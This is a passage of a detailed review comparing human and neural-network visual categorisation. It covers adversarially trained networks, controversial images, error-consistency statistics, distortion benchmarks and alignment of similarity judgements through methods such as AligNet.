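Many of Golan and colleagues' images showed no object, and it is debatable what a classifier should do with them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by searching only among the outputs of an image generator, so that every picture contained something like an object. They used four strong, adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two CNNs and two transformers, and made 1,008 images that two of the networks labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

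The four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people who saw an image agreed, the networks matched their choice only about 50% of the time.

The four networks' average agreement with people has to be about 50%, because the two networks behind each image always give opposite answers and a person's choice must match exactly one of them. The average therefore doesn't measure how far the networks as a group are from people. A truly human-like network would still have scored far above the others, and none did.

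Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which had no part in making the images, provide a better measure. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were selected because similar networks disagreed about them, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photos. Networks that better resisted adversarial changes did not agree with people more often. Feather and colleagues had likewise found no reliable link, among 25 adversarially trained networks, between this resistance and how well people recognised the metamers.

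Adversarial training also gave no protection against a newer kind of mismatch between people and networks. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered pictures until they looked like coloured noise, while the network kept its original, correct label with almost full confidence. A second network could still name 48.5% of the most heavily altered small photos. A pilot test included only five people, so the size of the gap between people and networks is uncertain, though its direction is hardly in doubt.

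Adversarial training has therefore narrowed the gap between networks and people in some respects. It makes metamers easier for people to recognise, and the small adversarial changes that fool the trained networks also affect people. But the networks' category boundaries still differ from people's.

Much less is known about vision-language models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that small changes to an image can still make such models describe it wrongly, if the attacker has full access to the image encoder. Making metamers requires the same access, which companies don't provide for their strongest models. Making controversial images requires only the model's answer probabilities, but tests of current chat models that use such images and human judges are hard to find.

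## Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

Metamers and controversial images come from a computer search, so they are weak evidence of how often people and networks differ on less artificial pictures. People and networks both make some mistakes on sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs, and researchers can check whether they make the same ones.

People and networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. A network that recognises cats by their fur may fail on hairless cats, while a person who goes by their outline may fail just as often on cats curled into a ball. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore compared people and networks picture by picture. They point out that observers who use the same method should find the same pictures hard, but finding the same pictures hard doesn't prove that they use the same method. Two sorting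 programs, for example, can put a list in the same order by different steps.

### Error consistency

It is tempting to count the pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, but accurate observers agree often by chance. If each is right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they never miss the same one. Error consistency corrects for this:

observed agreement = share of images both get right + share both get wrong

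expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The expected agreement is what the observers would reach if their errors were unrelated. Dividing by 1 − expected makes the maximum score 1.

Take two observers, A and B, who look at 100 images and are each right on 80:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 70 | 10 |
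| A wrong | 10 | 10 |

The observed agreement is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 ÷ 0.32 = 0.375. If A and B had missed the same 20 images, kappa would be 1. If they had no errors in common, it would be −0.25.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa as the share of results that B copies from A. This holds if the two are equally accurate and B copies A's result, right or wrong, on some of the images and classifies the rest independently. In the example, B copies 37.5% of the results and agrees with A by chance on 68% of the other 62.5%, which again adds up to 80% agreement.

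Kappa can't reach 1 when the accuracies differ. In one of the 2020 experiments, people named 75% of silhouettes correctly and the CNNs averaged 54%. Even if a CNN with that average accuracy had missed every silhouette that people missed, the observed agreement would have been 0.79 and the expected agreement 0.52, so kappa could not have exceeded 0.56. An observer who makes no mistakes has a kappa of 0 with anyone who makes some. As *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes, a network's kappa with people must therefore approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. A low kappa can mean that a network fails on different images from people, or only that its accuracy is much higher or lower than theirs.

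### Seventeen sets of altered images

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used the human answers from the earlier experiment with mixed images, such as the cat with elephant skin. They compared people with 16 standard CNNs and with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. Unlike the standard CNNs, CORnet-S has feedback connections.

| Pair of observers | Kappa on the mixed images |
|---|---|
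| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S had been called the best current model of the primate visual system, but it made nearly the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50. Its errors were no more like people's than those of AlexNet, which was then eight years old.

The mixed images probably exaggerate how much networks differ from people. Answers are scored by the category of the shape, so a network that follows texture gets most of these images wrong. The resulting large difference in accuracy between networks and people keeps kappa low, so the kappa values in the table partly reflect the same texture bias again.

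The following year, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 17 sets of altered images and 52 networks. Five sets consist of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, mixed images and photographs repainted in the style of paintings. The other twelve apply distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast or rotation, most of them at several strengths. In a darkened laboratory, 90 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and chose among 16 categories, giving 85,120 answers in total.

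The best networks were as accurate as people, or more so, on most of the test sets, and the size of the training set mattered more than the network's design. A vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people on average, and Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million, beat them by a wide margin. However, people saw each picture only briefly and would probably have done better with more time.

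On twelve of the sets, kappa between people and networks was still far below kappa between people, and the more accurate networks were no closer. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, mixed images and blurred photographs), a network's accuracy predicted its kappa with people almost perfectly, and CLIP and some other networks with very large training sets came much closer to people.

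This division may be partly due to how kappa is calculated. Networks had become more accurate than people on the twelve sets, but people were still ahead on the five. Becoming more accurate raises the highest kappa a network can reach if it is behind people, but lowers it if the network is already ahead. The same improvement in vision could therefore look like progress on sketches but no progress on noisy photographs.

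CLIP had the highest kappa with people of all the networks, and Geirhos and colleagues could not fully explain why. The amount of training data alone does not explain it, since Noisy Student had a comparable amount and a low kappa. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels supplied by CLIP did not become more robust, and a CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 did badly.

Networks seem to make similar errors largely because they learn from the same pictures. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs trained on the same photographs, had a kappa of 0.68. Two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on repainted ones, had a kappa of only 0.10. The difference was much smaller on silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67). If the training pictures do explain most of the similarity, the errors that networks shared in 2021, such as those on rotated objects, are not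 a fixed property of deep networks.

### How precise the numbers are

Kappa depends on the few images that at least one observer gets wrong, so it varies a lot from one sample to the next. Klein and colleagues measured this variation by bootstrapping. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the images in an experiment, with some images appearing twice and others not at all, and calculates kappa again. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form a confidence interval.

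For the worked example with 100 images, a standard formula gives an interval for kappa of roughly 0.15 to 0.60, which is compatible with either almost no agreement or a great deal. With 400 images the interval is still about 0.2 wide, which Klein and colleagues note is about the size of the difference between people and networks in the 2021 study. However, that study averaged over many conditions, so its overall scores are steadier than any single kappa.

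When Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than networks were with people. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. They found similar uncertainty in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to brains and behaviour. A version of CLIP came first on error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second. Claims that one network makes slightly more human-like errors than another therefore need larger experiments. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, difficult enough that accuracy is around 75%.

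Their reanalysis also shows that the comparison was somewhat unequal. Two people usually have similar accuracies, but a person and a network often don't, so kappa would tend to be higher between two people than between a person and a network even if everyone's errors were equally related.

### Distortions that are new to web-trained models

Noise and blur were good tests for networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. But models trained on a large part of the web have seen many noisy, blurred and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found web images that resembled the distortions in the most widely used older test. They then invented six distortions that are very unlikely to occur online, each at five strengths.

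| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: other photographs of similar colour replace the tiles of the image | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitch: blocks of the image and its colours shift sideways | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines: short, bent strokes redraw the image | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Checkerboard: alternate squares become lighter and darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
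| Shapes: circles, stars and squares cover the image | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers: small pieces of other photographs cover the image | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers. They saw each image for two and a half seconds, much longer than in 2021, and then chose one of 16 categories. The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% across the six distortions. The average person scored 47.0%, and the best human scores on each distortion averaged 55.2%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both date from 2024 and are far behind the chat models of late 2026.

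This is strong evidence that the accuracy of modern models does not depend on having seen a particular distortion before, but it doesn't show that they recognise the objects as people do. The stickers hide about two thirds of the object at the weakest setting and more than 90% at the strongest, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models then use what remains of the background. A model could correctly answer "boat" because some water is visible, even if it doesn't recognise the boat itself.

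Error consistency should help show whether people and models make the same mistakes. Kappa, which measures it, ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 in the paper's figure, but from 0 to 0.4 in its main text. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate than people without becoming more like them.

These values are weak evidence for that, though it may be true. Only one person viewed each image, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed. A value of 0.45 would be higher than the 0.331 between people on the mixed images.

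A large difference in accuracy also limits how high kappa can be. On the checkerboard images, the best model scored 98.6% and the average person 53.1%. Even if people also missed every image that model got wrong, kappa could not be higher than about 0.03.

Mixing distortion strengths has the opposite effect. Suppose two observers are each right on 90% of the weakly distorted images and 10% of the strongly distorted ones, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. If half the images are of each kind, the observers agree on 82% of them, while the agreement expected by chance is 50%, so kappa is 0.64. Kappa is above zero only because both observers find strong distortion harder. The 2021 study avoided this by calculating kappa separately for each strength. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with the whole list of human answers, which may have raised some of their values.

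### Distortions sorted by human difficulty

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* compares distortions by how hard people find them, so that a strong blur and a weak one no longer count as the same test. The researchers reused the human answers to 14 of the 17 sets from 2021 and gave each strength of each distortion a difficulty score:

logit(a) = ln(a ÷ (1 − a))

score = (average logit for the distorted images − average logit for undistorted images) ÷ standard deviation for undistorted images

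Here a is a person's accuracy. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where differences of a few percentage points matter more. For undistorted images, the average logit was 2.14 and the standard deviation was 0.28, so a distortion that lowers everyone's accuracy to 50%, where the logit is 0, scores about −7.6.

A clustering program sorted the scores into four groups: hardly any difficulty, mild, severe and extreme. People were only guessing in the extreme group, so the researchers left it out of the comparison with networks. Difficulty affected human errors more than the type of distortion did. People tended to fail on the same images under mild distortion, and often chose the same wrong label. Their errors differed more from person to person when the distortion was severe, and shared wrong labels became rarer.

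The researchers then tested 31 networks. For each network, they took the average of error consistency and the stricter measure of shared wrong labels. They divided this average by the value for pairs of people under the same condition, so a network that agreed with people as much as people agree with each other would score 1.

Vision-language models were the most consistent in making mistakes similar to people's. Vision transformers' mistakes were less human-like than those of the other two types under mild distortion, while CNNs' were less human-like under severe distortion, with error consistency falling almost to zero for heavy blur and noise. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of CNNs and vision transformers, but its results are clear.) No network agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

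Under mild distortion, the vision transformers were often the most accurate networks, but their errors matched people's poorly. It is less clear that their design is responsible. The vision-language models, versions of CLIP and the similar BLIP, had learned from far more images than most of the other networks, which were trained only on ImageNet. The group of vision transformers also includes EfficientNet, which is a CNN. The human data are limited too, with four people per condition and so only six pairs.

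### Agreement between people as a ceiling

Kappa between people is surprisingly low, at 0.331. Two people agree as much as if one had copied a third of the other's results and done the rest independently. Some of their errors must be accidents, such as a blink during a brief display or a wild guess. Others may reflect lasting differences in what people know or notice. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to show the same people the same images again and see which errors recur.

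People agree with each other only at a kappa of 0.331. A network with a kappa of 0.25 would therefore reach about three quarters of the human score, even though 0.25 is far from 1. This is why studies usually report a network's score relative to the human one.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* points out that a network can agree with people better than they agree with one another, so the agreement between people is not an upper limit. Suppose there is a common pattern of easy and hard images, and each person's results follow it on a share q of the images and are independent of it on the rest. Two people then have a kappa of q², because they agree beyond chance only on images where both follow the pattern. A network that followed the pattern on every image would have a kappa of q with each person. If the kappa between two people is 0.331, q is about 0.58.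 A network that reached 0.331 would agree with people as well as another person would, but it would not have captured everything that their errors have in common.

Disagreement among people doesn't explain every gap either. Reznik and colleagues showed participants generated images that two networks labelled differently, and looked separately at the answers participants had marked as certain. The majority choice of the other participants matched these answers about 93% of the time. The four networks, whose average is near 50% by design, matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, so none stood out as human-like even on these images.

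The four commercial models that stood out in *More Accurate, Less Human* have now reached the human level on one task, which used 80 silhouettes. The human level was the average kappa between pairs drawn from ten people. The best of the four, Claude Opus 4.6, tied with people, since its confidence interval includes that average. The other 30 models that were more accurate than people fell short, typically reaching 78% of the human value.

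The claim that no network agrees with people as well as people agree with one another is therefore out of date, at least for silhouettes. But 80 images is a small sample by Klein and colleagues' standard, and the gap was already narrowing on silhouettes and four other sets in 2021. Noisy or low-contrast images would be a harder test for these models, because networks had overtaken people in accuracy on them without making the same mistakes.

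## Comparing judgements of similarity directly

Some researchers ask people to judge similarity instead of naming pictures, because two observers can make the same naming errors and still disagree about which pictures are alike.

### Ratings, arrangements and odd ones out

The simplest method is to ask people how similar two pictures are. Peterson and colleagues, whose results for animals and furniture came up earlier, used a scale from 0 to 10. A set of n pictures has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so each of their sets of 120 pictures had 7,140 pairs. With ten ratings per pair and six sets, they needed 428,400 ratings. The method soon becomes impractical for larger sets, since 1,854 pictures would have 1.7 million pairs. Ratings also depend on how people use the scale, so one person may give a 7 where another would give a 4.

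An arrangement task yields many comparisons at once. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) analysed data from 16 people who had spent an hour dragging pictures around a circular area on a screen, putting similar objects close together. The first trial showed all 92 pictures. Later trials showed smaller groups, which the program chose to include objects whose similarity was still uncertain. These groups averaged 16 pictures, and arranging 16 pictures gives 120 distances. Because the screen is flat, four equally different objects can't all be placed equally far apart, although repeated trials with different groups help to correct this distortion.

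In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two. This avoids rating scales, and the third picture provides a context for the other two. A dog is probably the odd one out beside a cat and a lion, but not beside a cat and a teapot. The largest collection has about 4.7 million answers for photographs from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object. It covers less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets.

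People often disagree on this task. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used a separate set of 1,000 THINGS triplets that 30 people had all judged. A person's answer matched the most common answer of the other 29 only 67.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

### Predicting the odd one out

To predict a choice from a network, researchers first calculate the similarity of each pair of embeddings, usually as an inner product. The most similar pair belongs together, so the remaining picture is the odd one out. A softmax turns this into probabilities:

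P(C is odd) = exp(s_AB/T) ÷ [exp(s_AB/T) + exp(s_AC/T) + exp(s_BC/T)]

Here s_AB is the similarity of pictures A and B, and T is the temperature, which sets how decisive the choices are. For T = 0.5:

| Pair | Similarity | Similarity ÷ T | Exponential | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.05 | C | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.23 | B | 0.22 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.82 | A | 0.18 |

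Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the probability of C to 0.99. The temperature never changes which picture is most likely, so it doesn't affect accuracy if the model always gives its top answer. It matters when researchers want the model's choices to be as uncertain as people's.

The example also shows why there is a noise ceiling. If 60% of people choose C, 22% choose B and 18% choose A, even a model that reproduces these percentages exactly can't correctly predict a single person's answer more than 60% of the time. In the main THINGS collection, each triplet typically has one answer from one person, so about two thirds is close to the best possible score.

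### Early comparisons with photographs

Peterson and colleagues compared people's average ratings with similarities from several networks, of which VGG did best. They calculated how much of the variation in the ratings VGG explained, and drew maps and tree diagrams from both sets of similarities. People's ratings of animals formed clear clusters and a sensible family tree, but the network's similarities formed neither. When the researchers used the network's similarities to group new animal pictures, for example, some small land animals ended up with sea creatures.

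They then gave each entry in the embedding its own weight:

s(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

Here fᵢₖ is entry k of picture i's embedding, and wₖ is the weight of that entry. With the re-weighted similarities, most of the clusters and the family tree reappeared. The weights also helped predict behaviour that the researchers had not used to fit them. The researchers divided new pictures into categories using either the original or the re-weighted similarities, and 1,440 people learned the categories by trial and error. People learned the categories based on the re-weighted similarities more easily.

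Fitting 4,096 weights to only 7,140 pairs per set risks fitting noise in the data. Peterson and colleagues therefore tested the weights on pairs they had left out, but the pictures in those pairs could still have appeared in other pairs during fitting. Their stricter control, which gave the lower figures mentioned earlier, kept the test pictures out of the fitting entirely.

Weights fitted to one kind of object were nearly useless for another. Those fitted to animals explained 2% of the variation for furniture, while the unweighted network explained 19%. The researchers report much better results when they fitted weights to five sets and predicted the sixth, such as 63% for fruits. That figure is hard to reconcile with the stricter control, in which weights fitted to other fruit pictures explained only 36%.

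Jozwik and colleagues asked what kind of information the networks were missing. Fifteen people listed visible features of the 92 objects, such as "eye" or "red", and categories they belonged to, such as "face" or "animal". Another 14 people judged which of these applied to each object. The researchers then tried to predict the arrangements from the features, from the categories, and from each layer of AlexNet and VGG-16. In every case they fitted weights and tested them on pictures left out of the fitting.

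The last layer of each network predicted the arrangements better than almost all the sets of visible features. But broad and everyday categories predicted them better than any layer, and adding the networks to the categories did not improve the predictions further. VGG-16 was no better than AlexNet at predicting similarity, although it is much better at classifying photographs. Re-weighting improved the predictions of most of the late layers but not the early ones.

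The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because they had only the pixels, while the category lists came from people who already knew what the objects were. The task may also have encouraged people to think in categories, since anyone faced with 92 jumbled pictures is likely to start by sorting them into groups. Of the 16 participants, 15 said they did this.

### Line drawings and abstract shapes

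Mukherjee and Rogers asked similar questions about drawings. In their first experiment, 85 people saw a target sketch and chose which of two others was more like it. The 128 sketches showed birds, dogs, cars and chairs. The researchers used these choices to make a two-dimensional map of the sketches, then tested how well various descriptions could reproduce the distances between them. In a second experiment, 40 people did the same with 64 abstract shapes that don't resemble any real object.

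| Description | Variation explained, sketches | Variation explained, abstract shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Category (bird, dog, car or chair) | 91% | – |
| Parts, such as legs or wheels | 80% | – |
| Overall shape, ignoring size, position and rotation | 16% | 63% |
| ViT trained on labelled photographs | 43% | 64% |
| ResNet-18 | 73% | 68% |
| CLIP with a ViT | 84% | 79% |

For the sketches, category alone explained more of the variation in similarity judgements than any network did. Adding a network to category and the other simple descriptions explained at most another 1%. For the abstract shapes, which have no familiar category, the networks explained another 11% to 29% of the variation beyond the simple measures. Networks trained on photographs had therefore learned something about what makes unfamiliar outlines look alike, which we would not expect from the sceptical argument.

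The 91% makes people's judgements of sketches look simpler than they are. Most of the variation on the map is the distance between the four clusters, so a description that only places each cluster correctly scores very well. Category can predict an individual choice only if exactly one of the two options belongs to the target's category, as in about 37% of the trials. In the rest, such as those with three chairs, category doesn't favour either option. But people still agreed with one another more than category alone would predict, and simple measures of the picture explained part of the variation within each category. Mukherjee and Rogers had to combine a network with the other descriptions to predict people's choices as well as people agree with one another.

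CLIP's lead may come from learning with captions or from its much larger training set, and this experiment can't separate the two. The lead also depended on fitting. When the researchers used CLIP's original distances, without fitting, to predict choices about the abstract shapes, CLIP did worst of the five networks. Its embedding seems to contain the relevant information along with a great deal that people ignore.

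### Teaching networks the broad categories

The missing category structure is still a problem for newer networks. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to correct it in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, November 2025). They argue that networks represent fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad ones. A dog and a fish look very different, but people group both as animals. Training on labels does little to teach a network this grouping.

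Human judgements are too expensive to collect in the quantities needed to train a large network. The researchers therefore used a small set of them to make a "teacher", which then produced as many artificial judgements as they wanted. Their method, AligNet, has three stages:

1. **Make the teacher.** They took the image encoder of SigLIP, a vision-language model, and fitted a linear transformation of its embeddings to the THINGS answers. Besides re-weighting the entries of an embedding, such a transformation can mix them. The fitting used estimates of how likely people were to choose each picture, so the teacher also learned when people are unsure. A penalty on large changes kept most of SigLIP's fine distinctions intact.
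2. **Make the artificial judgements.** They ran ImageNet's training photographs through the teacher and sorted them into clusters of similar pictures. Each triplet contains two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gives each picture a probability of being the odd one out.
3. **Train the students.** They adjusted other networks until their probabilities for these triplets came close to the teacher's. A second penalty kept each network's weights near their original values.

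The measure of closeness in the last stage is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ p log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a picture and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18, as in the earlier example. A student that gives each picture one third has a loss of 0.15. A student that gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.31, although its top choice matches the teacher's. The loss therefore penalises students for being more certain than people would be, as well as for choosing differently.

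The teacher predicted 61.7% of unseen THINGS answers, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%. To test the students on different pictures, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected odd-one-out judgements on triplets from 473 people. Some triplets contained broadly different things, some contained things from one category, and some tested the boundary between categories.

| Triplets | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
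|---|---|---|---|
| Broad comparisons | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

All of the networks improved on broad comparisons, where the worst had started barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and they ended with nearly the same scores. Improvement was less even on comparisons within categories. The self-supervised network DINO started with the best score on these, 62.9%, and did not improve. Most of the networks already did well on category boundaries.

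The students' scores on broad comparisons exceed the agreement between people because of how the researchers calculated both. They compared each person with the majority of the others, and each network with the majority of everyone. Suppose 60% of people choose C on every triplet. A typical person then matches the majority 60% of the time, but a network that always chooses C matches it every time. A network that scores 69% therefore gives the usual answer more often than the average person does, but it could still score higher. On THINGS, where networks are compared with individual answers, a score that matched the agreement between people would be at the limit.

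The students also became unsure about the same triplets as people. On broad comparisons, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Two chat models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better untrained networks, but did clearly worse than the students. Stronger chat models have appeared since, but their scores on this test are hard to find.

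In one of the original networks, a ViT trained on labelled photographs, pictures of lizards were close to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Piekniewski suspected almost the same fault from his cat drawings, but here it shows in the distances between pictures and not only in a wrong label. After the further training, lizards were closer to other animals. More generally, pictures from the same broad category moved closer together and pictures from different ones moved apart.

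### Whether the change is useful

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether more human-like similarity also helps with ordinary computer-vision tasks. In one-shot learning, a classifier gets one labelled picture of each class and must recognise others. A network that represents lizards as similar to plants will generalise badly from one picture of a lizard labelled "animal". Training on the artificial judgements improved one-shot accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and test collection. The largest improvement raised DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds to 2.7 times its previous level.

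The students also did better on collections in which the training and test pictures show different subgroups of the same class. On ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains are good evidence that the new similarities are useful, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from human judgements and how much from imitating SigLIP, a strong network that had seen far more pictures than some of its students. When a student disagreed with a control network that had not been aligned with people, every participant agreed with the student more often than with the control. This is evidence that the human judgements made the students' similarities more human-like, though not necessarily that they improved classification.

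Tests of earlier methods for making networks more human-like are less encouraging. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had 91 people learn which gifts to deliver to each of two cartoon dinosaurs. One dinosaur might want metallic things and the other everything else. People had to work this out from feedback, and every trial showed a new THINGS photograph. In another task, 82 people learned which of two pictures had the higher reward. The researchers trained a simple model on each of 86 sets of embeddings, using the same pictures and feedback, then compared its predictions with people's choices.

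Several versions of CLIP predicted the choices best. Three sets of human-aligned embeddings gave no consistent improvement over the networks they were based on. One of the three came from a forerunner of AligNet that also used THINGS. The study shows that a model can fit similarity judgements better without fitting how people learn any better. It doesn't contradict the newer results, because it didn't include AligNet.

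### Context and comparisons between pairs

AligNet still gives every picture a fixed embedding. The model of Born and colleagues, which changed its choice between the dog, the canoe and the horse-drawn cart when the context was a deer, removes this restriction. A small network turns the embedding of the context picture into a matrix, A, and the similarity of two others becomes

s(i, j | context) = xᵢᵀ A xⱼ

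If A is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, it gives each entry of the embedding its own weight. With a deer as context, the matrix might increase the weight of whatever distinguishes animals from vehicles. The off-diagonal entries of A let the model stretch the space in any direction. Born and colleagues point out that people's attention is more limited and seems to favour certain dimensions. The matrix is also symmetric, so it can't reproduce the asymmetries that Tversky found.

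The model improved predictions for ordinary networks and for those trained with AligNet, so broad categories and context seem to be separate parts of the problem. The way the test was built makes the gain of up to 15% less surprising. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers then made triplets from the two chosen pictures and one that had not been chosen, which they labelled the odd one out. The right answer therefore depends on the central picture, and a model that doesn't receive that picture is bound to be at a disadvantage.

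For a newer benchmark, described in *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) asked 115 volunteers which of two pairs was more similar. Each volunteer made 25 choices, between two pairs of words, two pairs of pictures or two mixed pairs. On the picture comparisons, five CLIP-type models agreed with the majority between 58.5% and 63.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

These low scores are little evidence that the models judge similarity differently from people, because people hardly agreed with each other. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they made the same choice 52.8% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.056. That figure includes words and mixed pairs, so it isn't a ceiling for the pictures alone. The researchers formed the pairs at random, and a question such as whether a lamp and a river are more alike than a doctor and a spoon may have no good answer. The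 test also used only 100 picture comparisons, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, much more than the differences between the models.

### When the best-fitting network is the wrong one

Researchers often use similarity judgements to find which network is most like people, and they usually fit a transformation to each network first. Avitan and Golan tested whether this procedure can identify the right network, using 20 networks and the THINGS answers. With the most flexible transformation, which re-weights and mixes all the entries of an embedding, several networks came close to the noise ceiling and none was significantly better than all the others.

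They then ran a test in which they knew the right answer:

1. Fit one network, say network 7, to the human answers.
2. Let the fitted network answer new triplets in place of people, with the temperature set so that its answers vary as much as people's do.
3. Give these artificial answers to all 20 original networks and fit a new transformation to each.
4. Check which network best predicts artificial answers that were not used for fitting.

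Network 7 produced the answers, so it should win. With a few thousand triplets, the right network won less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000 it won less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million triplets, almost as many as the whole human collection, the success rate stayed below 80%. The procedure does better than picking a network at random, which would succeed 5% of the time, but most experiments are far smaller than THINGS.

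The procedure made systematic mistakes. It often chose a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 when another network had produced the answers. Networks that the transformation had changed most were the hardest to identify, because after fitting they no longer behaved much like the original versions. Giving every network the same number of adjustable values did not solve the problem. Even when the procedure only had to identify the type of training (labels, no labels, or images with text), it was right only 73.7% of the time with a larger set of 30 networks.

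Less flexible transformations make the right network easier to identify, but the networks then predict people's judgements less well. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing pictures on which the networks disagree, much as Golan and colleagues did with controversial stimuli. Real experiments are harder than this test in one respect, because none of the candidate networks is the human visual system. A high score after fitting therefore shows that a network can be made to predict people's judgements, but scoring slightly higher than another network is weak evidence that it works more like a person.

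### Latent in the network or added from outside

If a linear transformation is enough to make a network's similarities human-like, that likeness comes partly from the network and partly from the researchers. The transformation combines features the network already has, but the researchers use human similarity judgements to determine how to combine them.

A linear transformation can't add distinctions between pictures that the embedding lacks, just as it can't separate a pair of metamers. The distinctions that people use, such as between animals and vehicles, must therefore already be in the embedding in a fairly accessible form. Peterson and colleagues checked this by shuffling the embeddings' values before fitting the weights. The shuffled versions explained no more than 1% of the variation in ratings, so fitting alone could not produce human-like similarity.

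The other kind is how much each distinction counts, which comes from the human judgements. As in the doodle example, two observers with the same dimensions but different weights find different things alike, so re-weighting a network changes its measure of similarity rather than just revealing it. A flexible transformation can also add a lot, since it has a million adjustable values for an embedding with 1,000 entries. Avitan and Golan's results show that it can hide real differences between networks.

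The poor transfer from animals to furniture seems to favour the view that the weights come from outside the network, since a single human weighting recovered from animals should also have helped with furniture. But people don't have one fixed weighting. They may attend to fur and legs when comparing animals and to very different things when comparing chairs, so weights fitted to a narrow set of pictures may describe how people compare those pictures more than a general sense of similarity. The AligNet teacher needed only one photograph of each THINGS object, and its students did well on new pictures with new participants, so weights fitted to a broad enough set of objects evidently do capture something general.

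The best evidence that models already have human-like similarity comes from asking them for ratings directly. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had chat models rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. They used multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into an eight-dimensional space, then rotated and stretched it to line up with dimensions that people use. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the human dimension was 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for red or green hue. With ten dimensions instead of eight, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so the model encoded hue, but hue had little effect on its ratings.

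The researchers also put GPT-4o's original eight-dimensional space into the generalised context model, with no attention weights and only three adjustable values, to predict how people had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories. It predicted people's answers better than a space built from human similarity ratings. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so GPT-4o's advantage probably came more from noise in those ratings than from superior insight. Still, GPT-4o's similarities were good enough to predict what people would confuse, even though they had not been fitted to human ratings of these rocks.

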